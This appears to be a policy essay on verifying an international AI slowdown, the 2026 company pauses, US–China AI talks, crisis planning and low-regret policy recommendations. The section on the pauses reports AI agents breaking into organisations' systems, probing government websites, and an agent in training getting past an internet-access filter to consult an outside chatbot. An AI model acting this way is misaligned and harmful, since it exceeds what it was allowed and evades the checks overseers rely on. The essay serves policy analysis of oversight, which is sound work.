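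Power meters would help with verification, as would network taps, which record data passing between machines. For example, a deal might allow companies to run existing models but not train new ones. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of the model would take about 28 hours, while text answers need far less capacity. Training across many racks would become very slow, although developers might find methods that send updates less often. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that companies will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

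Inspectors could check declared work by repeating random pieces of it on computers they trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator first commit to a record of everything its chips did, so that it can't change the record after learning which pieces the inspectors picked. If they repeat one piece in 1,000, an operator that falsifies 3,000 pieces has a 5% chance of escaping detection (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The method fails if an operator can forge records that give the right answer when inspectors repeat the work, and researchers haven't yet found reliable tests for such forgeries.

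Such checks could expose valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a computer cluster that both sides help secure. The inspecting country supplies and guards the machines, while the inspected country controls what leaves the building, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has run a small pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

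Inspectors could also gather evidence by interviewing staff and meeting them regularly in person, so that an employer can't easily silence a whistleblower. A secret project with 500 staff has many more potential informants than one with 10.

| Method | Does it exist? | What it would take to build | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Partly, through export controls and sales records | Joint inspection of factories and a search for existing chips | Chips diverted before the deal |
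| Security features inside chips | Early versions, probably hackable | Much safer designs, and perhaps new chips | Flaws or back doors in the chips |
| Network taps | Not in a form ready for treaties | Vetted devices, and redesigned hardware for the strongest version | Encrypted traffic, if inspectors have no key |
| Power and other sensors | Not in a form ready for treaties | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better analysis | Small jobs within the margin of error |
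| Repeating declared work | As a research method | Trusted clusters and tests for forgery | Convincing false records |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Relatively little preparation | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | Yes | Little, for countries with capable agencies | Well-hidden work, and evidence an agency can't share |

Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, and replacing 4 million at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Technicians can attach some types of taps and sensors to existing machines, which avoids this cost, but precise monitoring might require millions of these devices.

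Estimates differ on when all this could be ready. Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten puts Plan A's monitoring technology one to two years away. He has recommended grants to groups developing it, so he knows the work but may be optimistic. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors with access to staff, machines and digital records could already make an unapproved training run very hard to hide.

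These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Inspectors with broad access could probably catch a careless company today. Catching a determined government without exposing military or commercial secrets is much harder, and Harack and colleagues assume that a deal must do both. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, governments would have to start with human inspectors and add verification devices later.

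### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A country might hide far more chips than that. A reader's comment on a list of open questions about the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the plan's supplement on covert projects, which estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. The central estimate equals about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, though inspectors might still find them later.

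A project with a small share of the world's chips may not be able to catch up with the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut has the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be about 36 times slower (6²). An acceleration that took the leader one year would then take that project about 36 years, or about 12 at the lower end of the interval.

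This calculation assumes that the hidden project doesn't benefit from other people's research. Suppose published methods make training three times as efficient each year. After a little over four years, the hidden project could train a model that would have needed a hundred times as many chips at the start (log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2). Inspectors could miss this training even if they had counted every legal chip correctly.

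Plan A is meant to limit this danger by making legal progress depend on larger training runs, which a hidden project can't copy. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant adds that breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the frontier uses have been rare. That record is reasonable evidence for the next few years, but a ban on large runs would give researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less computing power. The AI Futures Project itself wants more research on how much software progress would slow without large experiments.

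Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors could prevent a given capability indefinitely as chips and algorithms improve. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while society prepares for their spread.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have already stopped work several times without a treaty. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says OpenAI used its pause to tighten security and run more safety tests.

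Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. It described these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic, like OpenAI, decided for itself when to stop and resume.

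OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and by 25 September had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

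OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pause has ended, because the condition depends on the company's own confidence. In November, after the elections, Wiblin's list of questions for Congress to ask under oath still included which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were training and how much computing power they were using.

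These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop quickly and choose which work to stop, but weak evidence that it could hold back for the year or two that Amodei wants. Rodriguez points out that a company that stops for a month now falls about a month behind. If a rival had automated its research and was working five times as fast, the same pause would put the company five months behind. Companies will therefore find it harder to stop alone just as stopping becomes more important.

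### Washington and Beijing

According to Axios, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. They had already reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control in November 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed extending that agreement to other military uses.

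Commentators disagree about what such talks should attempt. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. It reports that the analyst Paul Triolo expects crisis management with agreed red lines rather than arms control. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to use it to gain time for work on controlling AI.

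An incident channel would make a slowdown safer, though it can't verify one. Inspectors will often find something ambiguous, such as unexplained power use. Baker and colleagues suggest that the country raising the concern should start by asking for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or impose a penalty. Even asking for an explanation requires a reliable way for governments to talk.

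China also has officials with relevant experience. Over four years, it has built a system of mandatory model registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These officials check whether companies follow the government's rules, but a treaty would also require other countries to check whether the government keeps its own promises.

Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Even if all of them voted to override a veto, they could still need 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. He sees broader support for barring companies from training more powerful models until they fix the weaknesses that let China steal model weights. Such a law would slow any company that couldn't meet the standard, and officials would have to verify the company's security instead of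 whether it was holding back. He also expects support for stricter export controls and action against chip smuggling, which would make it easier to account for China's chips.

### Controlling the people who can stop AI

Checks on AI companies could become a tool for controlling them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow every company except a favoured one. Inspectors would also learn which projects matter most to each developer, and officials could pass this on. The risk grows if the monitoring hardware can switch chips off as well as observe them. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

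Requiring two reviewers to approve a pause would stop more abusive pauses than requiring one, but it would also block more justified ones. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly approve 20% of abusive pauses and wrongly reject 20% of justified ones. If both must approve, only 4% of abusive pauses go ahead, but 36% of justified pauses are blocked (1 − 0.8²). A short emergency pause could therefore need one approval and an extension two. The second reviewer helps only if the two are independent, and two auditors appointed by the same president may make the same mistakes.

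Secrecy makes abuse harder to notice. If only a few officials and companies know what the most capable systems can do, others can't tell whether an exemption is justified. Plan A proposes publishing AI research, which would expose favouritism but also help hidden projects. Governments could instead publish the rules, every exemption and the reasons for each pause, while keeping dangerous methods confidential. That would reveal most unequal treatment, but not false claims about what a secret system can do.

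Lie detectors raise a similar problem. The AI Futures Project would like to speed up their development, if it happens openly, because reliable ones could expose secret projects. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because of the potential for abuse. Their caution seems justified, since a government that could reliably tell when inspectors and engineers were lying could also use the technology on journalists and political opponents.

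Another protection is to apply the rules only to very large projects, which spares universities, small firms and people's own computers. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this protection. If training became three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 after five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). Regulators would then either miss some dangerous projects or have to lower the size threshold and inspect many more people. A law could require a new vote before officials lower the threshold, so that a narrow power doesn't expand unnoticed.

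Expiry dates would stop emergency rules from continuing just because nobody repealed them. But a rule can expire while people still need it. Alexander points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine strained relations and New START lapsed in 2026. A fixed date would also encourage companies to stockpile chips and ideas, as a temporary ban would. Legislators could reduce both problems by voting on renewal well in advance and lifting limits in stages. They would still have to judge whether the danger had passed, and companies that profit from the rules might lobby to keep them.

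### A trial inspection

Two rival companies could test much of this without waiting for a treaty. Each would declare that a data centre was only running existing models. In some weeks, the company would train a new model there on 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the chips, without telling inspectors which weeks. The results would show how much training a company can hide, how long detection takes and how often inspectors raise false alarms.

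One example in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* of what verification could provide is proof that chips are running models and not training them. Amodo tests such methods itself, so an independent team should play the cheating company. If inspectors found 18 of 20 hidden training runs that used 10% of the chips but only 2 of 20 that used 1%, governments could enforce a limit on large runs but would have to plan for small violations. The companies could also plant invented trade secrets and see whether any reached the other side.

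The United States and China could then repeat the trial in a neutral country, with each trying to deceive the other's inspectors. To learn how much progress from better algorithms inspectors might miss, a developer could give a separate team 1% of its research computing power and all the published research, then measure how far behind the main team it was after a year.

The trial should also test the people who would give the orders. In one exercise, an official might demand a pause at a single company on weak evidence, and in another, there might be strong evidence but little time to act. If the reviewers approved the first pause or took a month to decide on the second, governments would need to change the procedure before giving anyone the power to use it.

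## Choosing a mix when the pace is unknown

Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and safeguards planned for one pace may fail at another. One response is to plan for the pace at which preparation matters most. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that this approach makes sense for technical research but is a mistake for strategy.

### Planning for a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to bring far more safety work. Researchers would know what kind of AI they had to make safe, which could make their work several times as valuable. Public concern might also multiply the amount of work, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. An extra researcher today would therefore add little in a slow takeoff and much more in a fast one.

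Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and leaves time for 100 units of safety work, while a slow one has an 80% chance and leaves time for 10,000. If the benefit of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total done in that scenario, a unit that helps only in a fast takeoff is worth 25 times as much as one that helps only in a slow one ((0.2 ÷ 100) ÷ (0.8 ÷ 10,000)). This assumes that early work can make a difference in a fast takeoff.

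Strategy is different because it can change the speed of AI progress. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of AI modelled closely on the brain, which would be hard to understand and control. If takeoff will be fast, that is a reason to oppose it. But being hard to understand may also make such a system slow to improve itself, so building it might make a fast takeoff less likely.

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 40% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one, and the two are equally likely. Suppose also that a policy would lower both chances by 2 percentage points but cut the probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 40%. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff would see only the fall from 40% to 38%, but the overall chance of a good outcome would rise from 60% to 62%.

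The pace of progress also affects who does the safety work. If progress is gradual, many faults appear in weaker systems first, and companies fix them because they want to sell reliable products. Researchers who start early should then look for problems that companies will neglect. In a sudden takeoff, people who are already worried have to do most of the research. In this respect, 2026 fits the gradual case fairly well, since companies are already working on faults such as cheating and deception. But companies have most reason to fix the faults that people notice, so hidden ones may remain.

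Some preparation is useful at any speed of progress because it takes calendar time. If a question needs six years of successive experiments, researchers won't answer it during a five-year takeoff, however many of them work on it. Engineers also need time to agree on good practice and teach it to everyone who builds powerful systems.

### Ten safeguards at three paces

The table assumes 12 months of warning at today's pace. This falls to 4 months at three times the pace and to 12 days at 30 times, which is roughly the ceiling in one estimate of software progress. "Can wait" means that people could start work after the first reliable sign of danger, and "build now" means that they must start before it. "Fails" means the safeguard probably wouldn't give enough protection even if it were ready. Most of the lead times come from recent cases, but the ratings are judgements.

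| Safeguard | Lead time | Gradual (12 months' warning) | Fast but continuous (4 months) | Explosive (12 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Months | Build now | Build now | Fails |
| Filters and monitoring against misuse | About 7.5 months | Can wait | Build now | Fails |
| Weight security against leading states | Years | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| Auditors inside companies | About 2 months | Build now | Build now | Build now |
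| Reporting laws | 12 to 51 months | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| Quick software repairs | 17 to 44 days | Can wait | Can wait | Fails |
| Biological defences | Up to 2 years | Build now | Build now | Build now |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Years | Build now | Build now | Fails |
| Pause by one company | Days | Can wait | Can wait | Fails |
| Verified international slowdown | Up to 5 years | Build now | Build now | Build now |

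Tests and auditors have to be in place before any warning, because they help to provide it. In an intelligence explosion, new generations of AI might arrive every two days, and Apollo Research could not reach a firm conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's alignment in three days. Auditors might not have time to judge each model's alignment, but they could still notice that research had accelerated or that staff no longer understood it.

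Anthropic's jailbreak project took seven and a half months, which fits within a 12-month warning period but not a 4-month one. Filters fail in the explosive case because they would soon face models much more capable than those their designers had tested. The lead time for software repairs assumes that organisations install them within two weeks. At three times today's pace, organisations that update only once a quarter would have almost no margin.

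Securing model weights, passing reporting laws, building biological defences and arranging a verified slowdown each take about a year or longer, but these measures could still help in an intelligence explosion if they were already in place. For example, protective equipment works against many diseases, and an existing slowdown agreement might prevent the explosion. Weight security is the least certain to help, because AI could also strengthen the attackers.

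Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance need years of legislative and administrative work, even if governments activate them only when jobs disappear. Retraining might fail in an explosion because new kinds of work may not appear quickly enough. A company could still pause within days in an explosion, but a 12-day pause would mean giving up about a year's progress at today's pace, and few companies would accept that.

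These ratings depend on the 12-month assumption. With two years of warning, a state could wait before starting on a law that takes no longer than California's did. Still, seven of the ten safeguards need an early start even at today's pace, so people who disagree about speed could agree to begin much of the same work. They would disagree more about which safeguards to rely on, since half of them fail in an explosion.

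### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top of the list. Britain put an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes preparing for AI crises with a method that defence planners already use. Planners ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without estimating how likely each one is. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on the probabilities.

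The first step is to build a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three features, each with two possible values, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already improved itself. This makes planners consider cases they might otherwise overlook. Of the 15 scenarios the US government wrote for national emergencies, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities it drew from them.

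Each government capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Reviewers decide whether the capability is relevant to a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in each scenario where it is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects. Under the "decisive-only" rule, it must also change the course of the crisis. Other rules select capabilities that nothing can replace, or cover only the worst scenarios.

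In a pilot, mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked highest under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, however, containing deployed models ranked first, counting in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions counted in only 4%. Containment mattered mainly in the worst cases. It was the only type of capability required in scenarios threatening human existence but not in other global catastrophes.

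The pilot is weak evidence for any particular ranking. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Rating all 65 once for each of the 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments. Coordination may also rank highest partly because it is useful in almost any emergency. That is a good reason to organise it early, but coordination can't stop a dangerous system without the means to contain it.

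Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with only half of them might get much less than half the protection. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks. The gap for biology is probably this small because existing health agencies can start work quickly, but vaccination takes a long time, so they may not finish in time.

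Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive first steps: name an institution to lead the response to each kind of crisis, and check which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist. They weight all scenarios equally because choosing different weights would again require prediction. But equal weighting also affects the ranking of capabilities. If planners added ten more cyber scenarios, capabilities useful against cyberattacks would rise in the ranking even though the danger had not changed.

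### Government scenarios and forecasts

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five futures for testing policies. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and accelerates rapidly in "Take-Off". The scenarios also vary in security, access to models, adoption, effects on jobs and international cooperation. They have no probabilities attached, and they leave out new British policies so that officials can test their own policies.

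Officials could test a plan to retrain office workers against different scenarios. In Slow Burn, job losses affect only certain sectors, so a small programme might be enough. In Transformation Economy, job losses are widespread and much of the profit goes overseas, so the government might need to support far more people with less tax revenue. Slow progress is not necessarily safe. In Open Frontier, AI improves more slowly, but many harms are still hard to contain with security measures.

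Mengesha and colleagues compared their library of crises with these five futures. Every crisis could occur in at least two of them, although most could not occur in Slow Burn. This tentatively suggests that a government need not believe in a takeoff to prepare for many of these crises. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers four scenarios for similar planning. Such exercises need regular updates. The Government Office for Science replaced a set of scenarios it had developed in 2023 because capabilities, investment and world politics had changed so much.

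Sarma and colleagues end their review of AGI forecasts with four principles. Decision-makers should take the shift towards earlier forecasts seriously, accept that experts may keep disagreeing, favour investments that help in many scenarios, and match the timing of each response to the problem. They recommend starting immediately with actions that take little time, because many preparations won't be ready under the shortest credible timelines.

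They also warn against using the cost of a catastrophe to justify any precaution. If a $100 million programme would prevent $10 billion of damage in an intelligence explosion, its expected savings exceed its cost whenever the chance of an explosion is above 1%. Planners could use the same calculation to defend almost any programme by imagining a large enough disaster. The calculation also leaves out harms that are hard to value in money, such as research that nobody starts because of a badly written rule.

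Sarma and colleagues are cautious about automatic tripwires too, since AI has passed many remarkable milestones without a major change in policy. They prefer indicators that prompt officials to reassess their plans. That works when officials have months to think, but with 12 days of warning, they would need to have authorised at least some responses in advance.

### 23 low-regret recommendations

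Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, look for US policies that would be worth having even if AI research never accelerates sharply. Their report for the Institute for Progress sets five criteria. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
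3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

They make 23 recommendations in seven areas.

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Require incident reports and protect whistleblowers |
| Government expertise | 3 | Give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year |
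| Risk management | 1 | Write guidelines for very rapid capability growth |
| Verification | 6 | Build a fully verifiable data centre |
| Resilience | 2 | Invest in defences against biological threats |
| The US lead | 7 | Close gaps in controls on AI chips |
| International cooperation | 2 | Develop guidelines with China |

More money for CAISI meets most of the criteria. It doesn't restrict development or slow the use of AI, and if research never accelerated, CAISI's staff could still test models for ordinary security risks. The fourth criterion is harder to meet, because Fist and colleagues want CAISI to place staff inside companies. If participation is voluntary, careless companies may refuse, leaving the burden to careful ones. Fist and colleagues also want CAISI to have direct access to a senior official and to inform export controls. This would give CAISI's experts more influence,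 but a company could also gain more by influencing CAISI.

Tighter controls on chips are harder to call low-regret. Chips have many harmless uses, so the controls affect far more than dangerous development and could slow the spread of AI abroad. The controls could lengthen the US lead, which the United States could use to manage risks and bargain with China. An existing agency would enforce them, so there is less need for a new regulator. But China may see the controls as part of a race and respond by investing more in its own chips. Someone who thinks racing is the main danger could regret this policy at any pace of AI progress. Seven of the 23 recommendations concern the US lead, so the list depends more on a particular view of China than its title suggests.

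The case for verification is stronger. Fist and colleagues note that even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology, and that a good cluster for testing it might cost tens of millions of dollars. Verification would also be useful without a slowdown. For example, companies could prove to one another that they had not trained models on dangerous virology data, without revealing the rest of their data.

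In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would set thresholds for dangerous automated research if pacing became necessary. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety work, public defences or new uses of existing AI. People who doubt that research will accelerate could accept such a rule, since they expect it never to apply. But Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks.

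### When safeguards conflict

Some safeguards that help at one pace do harm at another. The clearest conflict is between secrecy and openness. If an intelligence explosion is close, keeping weights and methods secret makes it harder for a thief or a hostile state to start its own. If progress is gradual, open models help defenders find weaknesses and let outside researchers check companies' claims.

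*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that if AI spreads widely before an intelligence explosion, governments may make better decisions and biological defences may improve, but more people may be able to develop biological weapons. The essay concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms, which seems more plausible for software than for biology.

Developers can resolve part of the conflict by sharing information about AI without releasing the model weights. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how much of their research AI does, how quickly capabilities are rising and what incidents occur, while keeping some details of new breakthroughs secret. This would give outsiders better warning, but it wouldn't help a hospital that needs a powerful model to test its own systems.

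Staged access is a compromise. The scores below are invented, and higher scores are better. Regret is how far a policy's score falls below the best available score at the same pace.

| Policy | Score if progress is gradual | Score if it is explosive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Keep the model secret | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Give defenders access first | 8 | 6 | 2 |

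Giving defenders access first is never the best policy at a known pace, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. Someone with a forecast might still reject it, because on these scores it has the highest average only if the chance of explosive progress is between one third and one half. Publishing does better below that range, and secrecy does better above it. A low-regret mix is therefore most attractive to people who don't trust any estimate of that chance.

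Rapid adoption creates a similar conflict. It helps hospitals and government agencies learn to use AI, and Fist and colleagues count it as a benefit in their second criterion. But if models soon become much more capable and turn out to be misaligned, they will already have access to important systems. Agencies could reduce this danger by limiting what each AI may do and staying able to work without it, though they would lose some efficiency.

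When two policies look equally good, starting with the reversible one is usually safer. A developer that keeps a model's weights secret can publish them later, but it can't recall published weights once others have copied them. This rule is less helpful in deciding whether to slow AI development, because although developers can resume work after a pause, any deaths caused by delayed treatments are irreversible.
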